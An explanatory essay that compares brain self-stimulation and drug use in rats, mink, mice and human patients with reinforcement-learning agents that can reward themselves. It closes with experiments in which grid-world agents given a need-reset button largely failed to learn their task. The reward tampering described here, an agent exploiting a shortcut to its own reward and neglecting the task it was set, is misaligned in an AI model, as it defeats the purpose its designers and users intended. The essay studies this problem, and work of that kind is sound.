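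Vinken and colleagues enlarged the simulated animal's enclosure by adding one or three new locations. The animal kept shuttling between the original two and rarely entered the others. An animal that had three locations from the start visited the two without food equally often. Without conditioned reinforcement in the model, enlarging the enclosure broke the routine, and the animal eventually visited every location equally. So in this model the pacing persists because the old route has acquired value that the new locations lack, and the animal seldom visits them to find out what they offer. A program that discovers reward tampering early could neglect its task for the same reason.

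The simulation produces lasting pacing without brain damage or relief from frustration, but that doesn't rule out either cause in real animals. Vinken and colleagues matched the model to real cases only in outline, but they make predictions that a zoo could check. An animal's route should include the place where it is fed, and an obstacle should make it change its route but keep pacing.

Late enrichment can still work, as it did for the rats that pressed less for a sugar signal after one night with toys. Those rats had been pressing for only ten days, whereas a zoo animal may have paced for years.

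### Boredom in caged mink

A bare cage might also make an animal more eager for stimulation of any kind. Meagher and Mason (2012), in *Environmental Enrichment Reduces Signs of Boredom in Caged Mink*, tested this in 29 mink on a research farm. Sixteen lived in wire cages with a nest box. The other 13 also had a tunnel to a larger cage with running water, shelves and objects such as rubber dog toys, and they got new objects every month.

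After about seven months, the researchers presented the mink with ten stimuli. Some were probably unpleasant, such as puffs of air and a glove that the mink associated with handling. Others had no obvious meaning, such as a scented candle, and a few were probably rewarding, such as a moving toothbrush to chase. A bored animal should take more interest in all of them, and an apathetic animal less. An animal that had lost the capacity for pleasure should take less interest in the rewarding ones but react normally to the unpleasant ones.

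The mink in bare cages behaved as if they were bored. They touched the stimuli sooner, including the unpleasant ones, and spent more time investigating them overall. They also ate more treats, although this result did not pass the researchers' stricter statistical test. They ate no more of their ordinary food, so hunger doesn't explain the extra treats. The enriched mink may have been less interested partly because they had other things to do. The researchers skipped the test when an enriched mink would not leave its toys and return to the home cage.

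A rat in a bare box might likewise press a lever for current partly because it has nothing else to do. Boredom could add to the attraction of a weak current, and it would help explain why rats in dull housing often take more of a drug. It can't be the whole explanation, since Olds found many electrode sites where rats had no interest in the current and some where they avoided it.

Contrary to the expected link between pacing and boredom, the mink that paced most tended to show less interest in some of the stimuli, and those that lay still with their eyes open tended to show more. Pacing might supply some of the stimulation that the cage lacks, which would make it a form of self-reward after all. Or the mink that paced might have been less able to respond to anything new. Meagher and Mason could not tell which, and none of these correlations passed the stricter test either.

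### Wild mice in running wheels

Caged mice run in wheels for long periods, and some researchers have suspected that this too is a stereotypy. If so, wild mice should ignore a wheel. Meijer and Robbers (2014), in *Wheel running in the wild*, placed one wheel in a green urban area and another in dunes closed to the public. Each wheel stood in a frame that small animals could enter and leave freely, with a tray of food to attract them and a camera to record them.

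The urban camera recorded 734 wheel runs by mice in the first 24 months, and the dune camera recorded 232 in 20 months. Shrews, rats and frogs also turned the wheels. Some of them, like the mice, left the wheel and came back within minutes to use it again. About a fifth of the mouse runs lasted longer than a minute, and the longest lasted 18 minutes. Laboratory mice about 200 days old run for similar lengths of time.

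Meijer and Robbers then stopped supplying food at the urban site for more than a year. Far fewer animals came, but the share of visits that included running rose by 42 per cent. Many of the mice that ran were too young to have ever found food there, so their running can't have been a habit formed while food was available.

Wild mice run in wheels even though they have room, company, novelty and places to forage. A rich setting doesn't remove the appeal of an activity that seems to be its own reward, but it may limit the time spent on it. The urban figure averages about one run a day for the whole site, although we can't tell from the counts how many mice lived nearby or how much each one ran. The recordings show no sign that running harmed the mice or kept them from eating, so the running was self-rewarding but not compulsive. Running in a wheel also takes effort and provides exercise, whereas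 an electrode rewards an animal for just pressing a lever.

### Patients who stimulated their own brains

Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University in New Orleans, began implanting electrodes in patients' brains in 1950. Most of the patients came from the back wards of state mental hospitals. According to Baumeister's *The Tulane electrical brain stimulation program* (2000), professional and popular accounts praised the work, with rare exceptions, for almost twenty years before it drew sharp public criticism in the early 1970s.

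The most notorious case is patient B-19, a 24-year-old gay man with epilepsy and depression whom Heath wanted to make heterosexual. Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality* recounts that he was in police custody for possessing marijuana when he agreed to take part, which casts doubt on how freely he consented. For limited periods, B-19 could press buttons on a device to send current to different parts of his brain. He once stimulated his septal region 1,200 times in three hours, about once every nine seconds, and he protested whenever Heath took the device away. He reported pleasure, alertness, warmth and sexual arousal.

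This is weak evidence of compulsion. Heath decided how long each session lasted, so we don't know whether B-19 would have stopped to eat, sleep or see other people. Elliot Valenstein, whose own rats had kept eating when food was always available, accused Heath of working without controls and reading what he wanted into the data.

A later case is much closer to compulsion. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman who had an electrode implanted in her right thalamus, a deep brain structure that relays sensory signals, to treat chronic pain. The current also gave her erotic sensations. According to the report, as quoted in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008), at her worst she stimulated herself all day, neglecting her hygiene and her family, and she developed a chronic sore on the finger she used to turn the dial.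 At times she begged others to limit her access to the stimulator, but she always demanded it back after a short break. She also frequently tampered with the device to try to make the current stronger.

This patient tried to change how much stimulation each use delivered, which a rat pressing a lever cannot do. Her attempt is closer than lever-pressing to what AI researchers mean by reward-function tampering. Her pleas for help also provide evidence that no animal could give, because they show that she wanted to stop, or at least to stimulate herself less, but could not.

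Her case suggests that a home and a family are not enough to prevent compulsive self-stimulation. However, pain may already have made much of ordinary life unrewarding for her, and we can't tell from one patient how much that mattered. Mind Hacks mentions another case from 2005, but case reports can't show how common such behaviour is, because doctors publish the unusual cases.

### Wanting without liking

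Pleasure may not fully explain why these patients kept stimulating themselves. Heath (1963), in *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, concluded from two patients that people will stimulate some regions at a high rate for other reasons, although he also promoted the idea that stimulation produced intense pleasure. In *Physical Control of the Mind*, José Delgado, another pioneer of brain implants, describes a man with narcolepsy who carried a stimulator for 17 weeks. The button he used most made him feel "good", as if he were building up to an orgasm, but he never reached one and often felt impatient and anxious. Portenoy's patient had attacks of anxiety and felt detached from herself during her last two years of compulsive use.

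Morten Kringelbach and Kent Berridge ask in Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain* whether self-stimulation is a good measure of pleasure. Berridge's *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* separates *wanting*, the pull towards a reward, from *liking*, the pleasure of getting it. In this account, the brain's large dopamine system produces wanting, while liking depends on a few small areas that are much easier to disrupt. Current that mainly reached the dopamine system could therefore keep a person self-stimulating without giving them much enjoyment.

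That would fit a patient who begs others to take the stimulator away and then demands it back. Relief from something unpleasant could also explain the behavior. Pressing the button greatly reduced the narcoleptic man's symptoms, which was reason enough to press it often, and the woman's electrode was meant to relieve pain. But if wanting can occur without liking, we can compare a computer program with these patients even though it feels no pleasure.

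### Heroin use after Vietnam

The best-known human evidence about a change of surroundings comes from American soldiers who used heroin in Vietnam. In 1971 the US military began testing soldiers' urine for opiates before they went home, and kept those who tested positive for about two weeks of detoxification. The government commissioned Lee Robins, who had already run long-term studies of drug use, to find out what happened to the men afterwards.

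Hall and Weier (2016), in *Lee Robins’ studies of heroin use among US Vietnam veterans*, report that Robins and her colleagues drew a random sample of 450 enlisted men who returned in September 1971 and a second sample of 450 who had tested positive. The researchers interviewed 95 per cent of the men 8 to 12 months after their return and asked them for urine samples. The test results generally matched what the men said.

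| Random sample of veterans | Share |
|---|---|
| Used heroin in Vietnam | 34% |
| Had symptoms of heroin dependence in Vietnam | about 20% |
| Used any heroin in the 8 to 12 months after returning | 10% |
| Became addicted again in that time | just under 1% |

These are percentages of all the veterans, including those who never used heroin. If everyone who was addicted in the first year home had been dependent in Vietnam, about one in twenty of the dependent men relapsed that year. At the three-year follow-up, 2 per cent of the veterans were addicted, and 5 per cent had been addicted at some point since coming home. More than 90 per cent of heroin addicts treated in the United States at the time returned to the drug within a year.

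Coming home took the men out of a war in which they had used heroin partly to cope with boredom, homesickness and bad sleep. They generally took it behind the lines or on leave, not in the field. The heroin available to them also changed. In Vietnam it was about 90 per cent pure and cost around $6 a day, so most users could smoke it. In the United States a $20 bag was at most about 10 per cent pure, and injecting was the most efficient way to use it. Most veterans said they could easily get heroin at home. They gave fear of addiction, arrest and illness, and the disapproval of friends and family, as their main reasons for not using it.

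The men continued to take cannabis, amphetamines and barbiturates at similar rates after they returned. If home had simply given them better things to do than take drugs, their use of these drugs should have fallen along with their heroin use. Hall and Weier put more weight on heroin's higher price, lower availability and stronger social disapproval. A higher price should reduce heroin use if demand for heroin is as elastic as rats' demand for brain stimulation.

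The comparison with treated addicts also makes the veterans look more unusual than they were. Most had used heroin for less than a year, few had injected it, and many had taken it less than daily. People in treatment had typically injected for longer, and were in treatment because they had not managed to stop on their own. The few veterans who became addicted again and sought treatment relapsed as often as other patients. The urine test may also have helped, since it gave soldiers a strong reason to quit before they left Vietnam.

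Some of the men also replaced heroin with alcohol, so giving up heroin did not end their compulsive drug use. The army let enlisted men drink only beer, and heavy drinking fell from about one in four men before Vietnam to one in six there. Hall and Weier report that by the three-year follow-up more than a third of the veterans had a serious drinking problem, especially those who had used heroin in Vietnam.

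## Mathematical models: how alternatives change the pull of a direct reward

Coming home from a war or moving to an enriched cage changes many things at once. In a mathematical model, researchers can change one of them at a time to see what effect each would have if the model's assumptions held.

### Herrnstein's equation

The psychologist Richard Herrnstein found in 1961 that pigeons divide their pecks between two keys in roughly the same proportion as the food they get from each. This is the *matching law*. In 1970 he extended it to a single key or lever by treating everything else the animal does as the second option. *Characterizing operant hyperactivity in the Spontaneously Hypertensive Rat* sets out the two assumptions behind this step. First, the rate of pressing *B* compares with the rate of all other behaviour as the lever's reward *R* compares with all other reward *R*ₑ:

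$$\frac{B}{B_{\text{other}}} = \frac{R}{R_e}.$$

Second, the two kinds of behaviour add up to a constant, *k*. Replacing $B_{\text{other}}$ with *k* − *B* and solving for *B* gives

$$B = \frac{kR}{R + R_e}.$$

The constant *k* is how fast the animal would press if nothing else were rewarding. Suppose *k* is 100 presses a minute and the lever gives either 60 or 6,000 units of reward an hour.

| Other reward (*R*ₑ) | Presses a minute when *R* = 60 | Presses a minute when *R* = 6,000 |
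|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86 | 99.8 |
| 60 | 50 | 99 |
| 300 | 17 | 95 |

Making the surroundings thirty times as rewarding cuts pressing for the weaker reward by four-fifths, but pressing for the stronger one by only about 5 per cent. To halve pressing for the stronger reward, the surroundings would have to match its 6,000 units an hour, which is more than any realistic cage could offer.

But an experimenter can't strengthen an electrode's reward without limit. *The effect of probability discounting on reward seeking* explains that reward intensity follows an S-shaped curve as the stimulated neurons fire more, so it eventually levels off. Whether a real electrode belongs in the right-hand column therefore depends on how high that plateau is compared with natural rewards. Conover and Shizgal's rats always chose a strong enough current over a sugar solution, so the plateau can be higher than the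 value of at least that reward.

*The Importance of Herrnstein's Mathematical Statement of the Law of Effect* (McDowell, 1982) reviews the evidence for the equation. Bradshaw, Szabadi and Bevan paid people for pressing buttons on variable-interval schedules, in which a reward becomes available after an unpredictable wait and the next press collects it. Across 20 sets of data, the equation accounted for an average of 96 per cent of the variation in pressing. In one experiment, the first button always paid 70 times an hour, while the researchers varied the second button's rate from 5 to 211 times an hour. The more often the second button paid, the less people pressed the first, and the decline closely followed the curve the equation predicted.

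The estimates of *R*ₑ also look sensible. For four people in a small, bare room, it was worth between 6 and 10 payments an hour. McDowell also studied an 11-year-old boy whose family's reprimands kept him scratching himself. In the family living room, with the television on, his *R*ₑ was worth about 50 reprimands an hour. The higher figure fits the idea that the living room was a richer setting, although reprimands and payments are different units.

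*R*ₑ measures how much a person values everything else *relative to* the reward for pressing, so a change in the person can alter it as much as a change in the surroundings. In two people with manic and depressive episodes, it was lower than normal during mania and higher during depression, although the task was the same.

The equation also assumes that other rewards can substitute for the reward from the lever. McDowell notes that this assumption can fail badly with food and water, since giving an animal free water may make it work harder for food. Heroin and saccharin, which Kearns classed as complements, would violate it in the same way.

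A self-stimulation lever differs from a variable-interval schedule because faster pressing brings proportionately more reward. If each reward takes *P* presses, then *R* = *B*/*P*, and Herrnstein's equation simplifies to

$$B = k - P R_e$$

until *B* reaches zero. (Here presses and rewards both have to be counted over the same unit of time.) With *k* at 100 presses a minute and other activities worth 10 rewards a minute, the animal presses 90 times a minute when a reward takes one press, 50 times when it takes five, and not at all when it takes ten.

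In this model, total work falls as each reward requires more presses, so demand is elastic. That fits Hursh and Natelson's results for brain stimulation, but not their results for food or the mice that seemed to press faster to keep up their supply of light when each flash took more presses. Because the formula multiplies *P* by *R*ₑ, it predicts that enrichment makes the most difference when the lever requires a lot of work. Consistent with this, enriched rats gave up sooner than isolated ones when each dose of amphetamine required more presses.

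### Matching and maximising

A reward maximiser that can do only one thing at a time and knows the reward for each option should always choose the largest, rather than divide its time in proportion to the rewards. If the lever were worth 60, it would press constantly when the alternative was worth 59 and never when the alternative was worth 61. An animal that followed Herrnstein's model would press about 50 times a minute in both cases.

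Animals usually switch even more gradually than Herrnstein's original law implies. Researchers describe their choices with a more general version,

$$\log\frac{B_1}{B_2} = a \log\frac{R_1}{R_2} + \log b,$$

where *b* is a bias towards one option and *a* is sensitivity to the difference in reward. Exact matching corresponds to *a* = 1, while an ideal maximiser would have an infinitely large *a*. *Within-Session Matching Analyses to Quantify the Effects of Individualized Preferred Interactions* gives a typical value of about 0.8 for animals. If an alternative pays five times as much as the lever and there is no bias, exact matching leaves the lever 17 per cent of the responses, and a sensitivity of 0.8 leaves it 22 per cent.

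Animals that switch gradually in this way may still be maximising reward. *The dopamine circuit as a reward-taxis navigation system* describes the usual experiment, in which each place runs out of reward when the animal collects it and gets more after a random wait. A maximiser would also check the poorer place now and then, because a reward might be waiting there. The simulated agent in *Adaptive effort investment in cognitive and physical tasks* weighs reward against the effort of responding quickly. Its response rate follows the same kind of curve as Herrnstein's, even though the agent has no matching rule.

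When two levers give fixed but different amounts of reward for every press, even the matching law leads to all-or-nothing choice. An animal that pressed both equally would get more reward from the better lever, so to match, it would have to press that lever more. This would widen the gap in reward, and the animal would have to keep shifting until it pressed only the better lever. An electrode that rewards every press may therefore produce abrupt switching in rats as well as in programs. A program still in training may switch less abruptly than an ideal maximiser, because it is trying different actions and its estimates of their value are rough.

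The difference between matching and maximising matters most when enrichment is modest. If the lever is worth 60, raising *R*ₑ from 10 to 50 would cut a matching animal's pressing from 86 to 55. The same increase would have no effect on a maximiser, so an experimenter might wrongly conclude that alternatives don't matter. A further increase to 70 would make the maximiser stop pressing altogether.

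### Finding the lever

A direct reward can't influence an animal's choices until the animal has pressed the lever. Suppose an agent picks at random from *n* equally likely actions at each step, and one of them is pressing. Its chance of pressing is 1/*n* per step, so the first press takes *n* steps on average. This is 5 steps in a bare box with 5 possible actions and 50 steps in a richer box with 50.

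The chance that it has not pressed the lever after *t* steps is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^t.$$

If an agent picks actions at random, the chance that it has not found a one-action shortcut after 100 steps is practically zero in the bare box, which has 5 actions, but about 13 per cent in the rich one, which has 50. A shortcut that requires three particular actions in a row is much harder to find. The chance of getting them right on any one attempt is 1 in 125 with 5 actions and 1 in 125,000 with 50.

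If pressing the lever gives more reward than any other action, the best policy in both boxes is to keep pressing it once the agent has found it. The extra actions delay the habit but don't make the agent less inclined to form it. For a program, the delay may be permanent if training ends before the program finds the shortcut.

An experimenter can separate discovery from preference by making sure every animal has tried the lever, then comparing how much the animals press once their rates have settled. In the housing experiments, living in groups only delayed rats' heroin habit, while new objects reduced fentanyl intake in rats that had already learned to take it. Only the second result suggests a lasting change in preference. The number of available actions can't explain the heroin delay, because grouped and isolated rats took the drug in the same kind of small box.

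### An error that learning cannot cancel

David Redish's model of addiction starts from *prediction-error learning*, in which a learner adjusts its estimates by comparing what it expected with what it got. Let *V* be the estimated value of being at the lever, *R* the reward for pressing, *V*′ the value of the situation that follows, and γ the discount factor. The prediction error is

$$\delta = \gamma(R + V') - V.$$

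The learner then adds a fraction η of the error to its estimate, so that the new *V* equals the old *V* plus ηδ.

Suppose food gives a reward of 1, nothing of value follows, γ is 1, and η is 0.5. If *V* starts at 0, the first error is 1 and *V* rises to 0.5. The second error is 0.5 and *V* rises to 0.75. As *V* approaches 1, the error approaches 0, and learning stops because the animal fully expects the food.

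Many dopamine neurons fire as if they were signalling this error. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* describes recordings from monkeys in which 55 to 80 per cent of the neurons fired more when a reward was unexpected and less when an expected reward failed to arrive. Their firing didn't change when a fully expected reward arrived.

Cocaine raises dopamine chemically, however well the animal expects it. Redish (2004), in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, therefore added a drug effect *D* to the error and did not let the error fall below it:

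$$\delta = \max\{\gamma(R + V') - V + D,\; D\}.$$

The table compares food with a drug that gives the same reward of 1 but also has a *D* of 0.2. (Redish's simulations used 0.025, which has the same effect more slowly.)

| Press | Food: error | Food: new value | Drug: error | Drug: new value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.30 | 1.05 |
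| 4 | 0.13 | 0.94 | 0.20 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.20 | 1.25 |

From then on, every dose adds another 0.1. After 100 doses the drug's estimated value is 10.75, although each dose still gives a reward of 1.

The runaway growth happens only because the error can't fall below *D*. Without that rule, the error would reach zero at a value of 1.2, and the drug would be just a slightly larger reward. A program that can raise its own reward normally has no such rule, so its estimate rises to match the new reward and then stops. The "drug" in *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents* also works this way, although the paper borrows Redish's theory.

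A program's estimates would keep growing only if it interfered with the error itself or had a fault that kept producing errors. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* simulates such a fault. Its agent uses a simplified representation of its situation that stays fixed during learning, and it still gets a large positive error at the goal after many repetitions, even without a drug.

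In Redish's model, a better alternative delays addiction. With the numbers above, an alternative worth 3 remains more valuable than the drug until the 23rd dose, and one worth 10 until the 93rd. Redish therefore expected that rewarding people for staying off a drug would work best early on. But the simulated agent takes that many doses only because it chooses in proportion to value, so it sometimes takes the drug even when the alternative is worth more. An agent that always chose the most valuable option, and had already learned about the alternative, would take too few doses for the drug's value to overtake the alternative's.

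The model also predicts that demand for a drug becomes less elastic with experience, while demand for natural rewards does not. If an electrode works by releasing dopamine, demand for brain stimulation should also become less elastic. Hursh and Natelson's results are evidence against this. This may be because the electrode's reward doesn't have to pass through dopamine neurons, as *Dopamine neurons do not constitute an obligatory stage* argues.

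Redish considered unlimited growth in value "highly unlikely", because the brain compensates for repeated doses. In a variant of the model where dopamine lost 1 per cent of its effect with each dose, all values stayed finite and the simulated agents behaved much as before.

### Tests of Redish's model

One test of Redish's model uses *blocking*. An animal that has learned that a light predicts food learns little about a tone that is later presented with the light before the food. It already expects the food, so there is no prediction error to learn from. In the model, cocaine always produces a prediction error, so an animal should learn about the tone when cocaine is the reward.

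Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2007) tested this prediction in *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus*. Redish (2021) acknowledges in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* that the animals showed blocking even with the drug.

Marks and colleagues (2010) tested the claim in Redish's model that every dose adds value. They trained rats to press two levers for the same dose of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. Under the model, the remaining lever should have gained value, because even a small dose produces a positive error. If the rats were learning what dose to expect, it should have lost value. The results did not fit the model.

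A more successful prediction of the model is that an experienced animal should have one surge of dopamine at the signal for a drug and another when the drug arrives. Aragona and colleagues found both surges in 2009, but in different parts of the nucleus accumbens, a more complicated pattern than the model's single error signal.

Jaffe and colleagues then asked whether the model might apply to only some animals. In 2014 they tested blocking with food and nicotine. All the rats showed blocking with food, and most showed it with nicotine. The rats that responded most strongly to nicotine did not show blocking with it, as Redish had predicted.

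Redish now suggests that runaway value may describe the minority of animals that become addicted, while most take a drug to keep a certain level of it in their bodies. That would fit the Bordeaux laboratory's finding that about one rat in ten preferred cocaine to sweet water. But nobody has shown that the rats that don't show blocking are the ones that choose a drug over an alternative or accept shocks to get it. So far, the experiments are evidence against the model as a description of most animals that take cocaine.

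### Reward as the reduction of a need

The models so far treat the size of a reward as given. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derive it from the animal's needs. The body has an ideal level of energy, water, temperature and so on. *Drive* measures how far the body's current state *H* is from those ideals, and reward is the amount by which drive falls:

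$$r_t = \text{drive}(H_t) - \text{drive}(H_{t+1}).$$

Suppose food is the animal's only need, and drive is the square of the shortage. An animal 10 units short has a drive of 100. A meal of 4 units leaves it 6 short with a drive of 36, so the meal gives a reward of 64. A second meal leaves it 2 short and gives a reward of 32. The third overshoots the ideal by 2, which leaves the drive unchanged and gives no reward. A fourth gives a reward of −32.

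Adding up the rewards over time cancels every drive except the first and the last:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t = \text{drive}(H_0) - \text{drive}(H_T) \le \text{drive}(H_0).$$

The total can never exceed the drive the animal started with, in this case 100. Keramati and Gutkin's proof implies the same limit when later rewards count for less. The animal gains nothing by going hungry to enjoy another meal, because growing hungrier subtracts as much reward as eating adds back. If a programmer rewarded relief but subtracted nothing for growing need, this limit would disappear, and an agent could collect reward forever by repeatedly creating a need and satisfying it.

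The limit also depends on the animal judging its food correctly. Keramati and Gutkin propose that an animal uses taste to estimate how much a food will reduce its need. Saccharin tastes nourishing but isn't, so the need remains and the next drink seems just as useful. A device that actually eliminated the need would stop giving reward until the need returned. Programmers have given simulated agents such devices.

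Some rewards may have little to do with need. To explain why people overeat rich food, Keramati and Gutkin add a constant *T* to the reward for each portion, which makes their simulated animals eat past the ideal level. If drive is the square of the shortage, adding *T* has the same effect as raising the ideal level by *T*/(2*K*), where *K* is the nourishment in a portion. With *T* at 32 and *K* at 4, the animal aims for 4 units more than it needs.

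Brain stimulation provides no nourishment. As *K* approaches zero, the new target moves infinitely far away, so nothing in this version of the model would make the animal stop. That matches Shizgal and Conover's finding that a full gut barely reduces the value of stimulation.

The theory's prediction about enrichment also conflicts with Herrnstein's. In the form of drive that Keramati and Gutkin favour, a strong need makes satisfying a different one less rewarding. If drive is the square root of the sum of each shortage raised to the fourth power, reducing a food shortage from 2 units to 1 gives a reward of 3 when the animal needs nothing else. If the animal is also 3 units short of water, the same food gives a reward of only about 0.8. Meeting an animal's other needs should therefore make food more attractive, whereas in Herrnstein's equation any extra reward from elsewhere reduces the work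 the animal does for food.

We can learn little from either prediction about toys or companions in a homeostatic model. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that their theory does not yet cover novelty or social reward, which are most of what an enriched cage provides.

### What the models predict about enrichment

| Model | Effect of richer surroundings | What the prediction depends on |
|---|---|---|
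| Herrnstein's equation | Pressing falls gradually, but hardly at all if the lever's reward is very large | The other rewards are available during the test and can substitute for the lever's |
| Reward maximiser | No change until an alternative is worth more than the lever, then pressing stops | The agent knows what each option pays |
| Random exploration | The first press comes later, but the final preference is the same | The agent keeps exploring until it finds the lever |
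| Redish's model | A better alternative delays the preference for the drug | The drug's error never falls below *D*, and the agent keeps taking the drug sometimes |
| Homeostatic reward | Meeting a need removes the rewards for meeting it, but not a reward unrelated to need | The agent judges its needs correctly, and a growing need costs it reward |

Enriched rats took less of a drug in a plain test box, where every rat had the same *R*ₑ. Herrnstein's equation can also account for this if upbringing changes how much the drug is worth to the rats. If enrichment halves *R* and *R*ₑ is 60, pressing for a weak reward falls from 50 to 33 when *R* drops from 60 to 30, but pressing for a strong one falls only from 99 to 98 when *R* drops from 6,000 to 3,000. This agrees with Zentall's report that enrichment makes rats less sensitive to amphetamine mainly at low doses.

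Even so, a model that represents the surroundings with a single number can't explain every result. *Opposite environmental gating of the experienced utility (‘liking’) and decision utility (‘wanting’)* reviews evidence from rats and people that the setting affects the value of heroin and cocaine in opposite directions, and argues that a model in which all drugs are rewarding for the same reason can't account for this. The effect of a richer cage on self-stimulation might likewise depend on where the electrode is. Most reinforcement learners avoid this complication because they are designed so that one unit of reward can always replace another, which is often not true of animals.

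## Simulated agents given a way to reward themselves

Keramati and Gutkin's limit on total reward suggests a safeguard. If an agent's extra reward comes only from relieving its needs, an artificial way of relieving them can give it no more total extra reward than the drive it started with. The agent should collect that amount and then work on its task. Chase Metoyer tested this in two studies from November 2026, recording most of the predictions before training the agents. The extra reward stayed within the limit, but almost none of the agents given an artificial shortcut learned the task.

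### A button that resets three needs

In the first study, Metoyer used two small grid-world tasks. In DoorKey, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it has to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. Solving either task earns a reward of nearly 1 if the agent is quick and 0.1 if it finishes on the last step.

The agent also has three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open things. Each need starts the episode at 0.5 and grows a little at every step, up to a maximum of 1. A new view lowers the first need by 0.1, while picking up the key or opening the door removes the corresponding need completely. The drive is the sum of the squared needs,

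$$D = h_{\text{view}}^2 + h_{\text{pick up}}^2 + h_{\text{open}}^2,$$

and, as in Keramati and Gutkin's theory, the agent gains reward when the drive falls and loses it when the drive rises. This comes on top of the reward for the task.

One of the agent's seven actions normally does nothing. In some runs, Metoyer made this action a button that resets all three needs to zero. Pressing it on the first step gives a reward equal to the whole starting drive, 3 × 0.5² = 0.75.

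Further presses bring no net gain. Suppose each need grows by 1/160 per step and the agent lets them grow for 100 steps after a reset. Each need reaches 0.625 and the drive reaches 1.17, so the agent loses 1.17 in reward along the way. The next press gives back exactly 1.17. The limit also holds when a discount factor γ shrinks later rewards. Over three steps, for example, the agent collects

$$(D_0 - D_1) + \gamma(D_1 - D_2) + \gamma^2(D_2 - D_3) = D_0 - (1-\gamma)(D_1 + \gamma D_2) - \gamma^2 D_3.$$

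Neither subtracted term can be negative, and pressing the button only sets one drive to zero. Longer episodes follow the same pattern. The agent therefore can't collect more than 0.75 from its needs, with or without the button.

Solving the task yields much more reward. Metoyer worked out the shortest solution for 200 DoorKey layouts, and the median was 17 steps. An agent that presses the button once and then follows a route of that length earns about 1.7 before discounting. Even on the worst layout, the best combination of pressing and solving earns 1.46 after discounting, almost twice what any failed episode can earn. The best policy presses the button once or twice and still solves the task. Metoyer made these calculations after the experiments, but they depend only on the rules of the tasks, not on how the agents behaved.

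### Agents that never learned the task

Metoyer trained the agents for two million steps per run with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. A run counted as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90 per cent of episodes over the last tenth of training. In DoorKey, Metoyer varied how fast the needs grew and whether PPO rescaled its feedback by judging each action relative to the others in the same small batch of experience.

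| Growth of needs per step | Feedback rescaled? | Solved without button | Solved with button | Steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/160 | Yes | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 1/160 | No | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 9.6% |
| 1/40 | Yes | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 27.0% |
| 1/40 | No | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 18.9% |

Without the button, 71 of 80 runs solved DoorKey and all 20 runs solved KeyCorridor. With the button, 2 of 80 runs solved DoorKey and none of the 20 runs solved KeyCorridor.

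These agents did not behave like rats at a lever. At the slower growth rate, the trained agents pressed the button on fewer than 14 per cent of steps, the rate expected from choosing among the seven actions at random. Their other choices were also nearly random. Entropy, which measures how random a policy's choices are, ranges from 0 when each choice is fully predictable to 1.95 when all seven actions are equally likely. Median entropy was between 1.84 and 1.94 in the DoorKey runs with the button, and between 0.07 and 1.14 in the matching runs without it. The agents with the button usually picked up the key, but they opened the door in only about one episode in six.

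When Metoyer replayed the trained agents on the 200 layouts, they collected 93 to 96 per cent of the maximum relief, but their total reward was about 0.7, less than half of what they could have earned. The learning algorithm had failed to find the better policy. The agents gave up reward by their own measure, which the first section treated as the mark of compulsion in a program, but they hardly had a preference, unlike a rat that single-mindedly starves at a lever.

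Metoyer's untested explanation is that an agent acting at random with the button available already relieves its needs well enough. Over 640 steps, a random agent presses the button about 91 times, so its needs never grow large. The algorithm gets frequent feedback about when to press but only occasional feedback about reaching the goal. Where it rescales feedback within each batch, the feedback about pressing may outweigh the feedback about the goal.

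The training logs fit this account. All but one of the 80 DoorKey runs with the button reached the goal at least once, typically within the first 30,000 steps. Of the 77 that reached it and still failed, only seven had partly learned the task before their performance declined. The agents found the better reward by chance but did not learn to return to it. Vinken and colleagues' simulated animal had a similar problem when its enclosure grew and it seldom visited the new locations.

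With rescaled feedback and slow growth, agents rewarded for both the task and relief solved DoorKey in all 20 runs, while agents rewarded only for the task solved it in 11 of 20. The needs themselves therefore did not cause the failures. When the button was added, agents rewarded for both solved only 1 of 20 runs, so a reward they could give themselves led to fewer solved runs than no extra reward.

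### Charging for each press

Metoyer then subtracted a fixed amount from the reward at every press, in DoorKey with rescaled feedback and the slower growth rate. The last column is the average success rate over all of training, so a higher figure means the agents learned sooner.

| Cost per press | Solved | Steps spent pressing | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% | 0.04 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% | 0.15 |
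| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% | 0.60 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% | 0.82 |
| No button | 20 of 20 | – | 0.90 |

A penalty of 0.1 was enough to deter pressing, even though the first press gave a reward of 0.75, because an agent that solves the task gets most of that reward anyway when it picks up the key and opens the door. The button only provides it sooner. On a smaller grid with two of the three needs, Metoyer calculated that the best policy with a free button gained only 0.012 more reward than the best policy without one, and that pressing stopped being worthwhile at a penalty of about 0.011. The trained agents' behavior changed sharply between penalties of 0.01 and 0.1, which is consistent with this threshold, although the third need could raise it.

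This is a favourable case for a designer. An electrode gives a rat something the rest of its box doesn't, and many forms of tampering would give a program more reward than its task could. A small penalty would not deter an agent from pressing a button that gave it a reward of 10 each time. A penalty also works only if the training system can recognise tampering, which was easy here because Metoyer had built the button.

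The agents also varied less from one to another than the mice that had to accept foot shocks for stimulation, some of which persisted while others gave up. With a penalty of 0.1, seven of the 20 agents still averaged at least one press per episode, but all of them solved the task.

### What Metoyer expected and did not find

Nine of the study's 23 hypotheses failed. In one of them, Metoyer predicted that only three of 20 agents would solve the task when the penalty for pressing was 0.1, because PPO agents would keep pressing after it had stopped being worthwhile.

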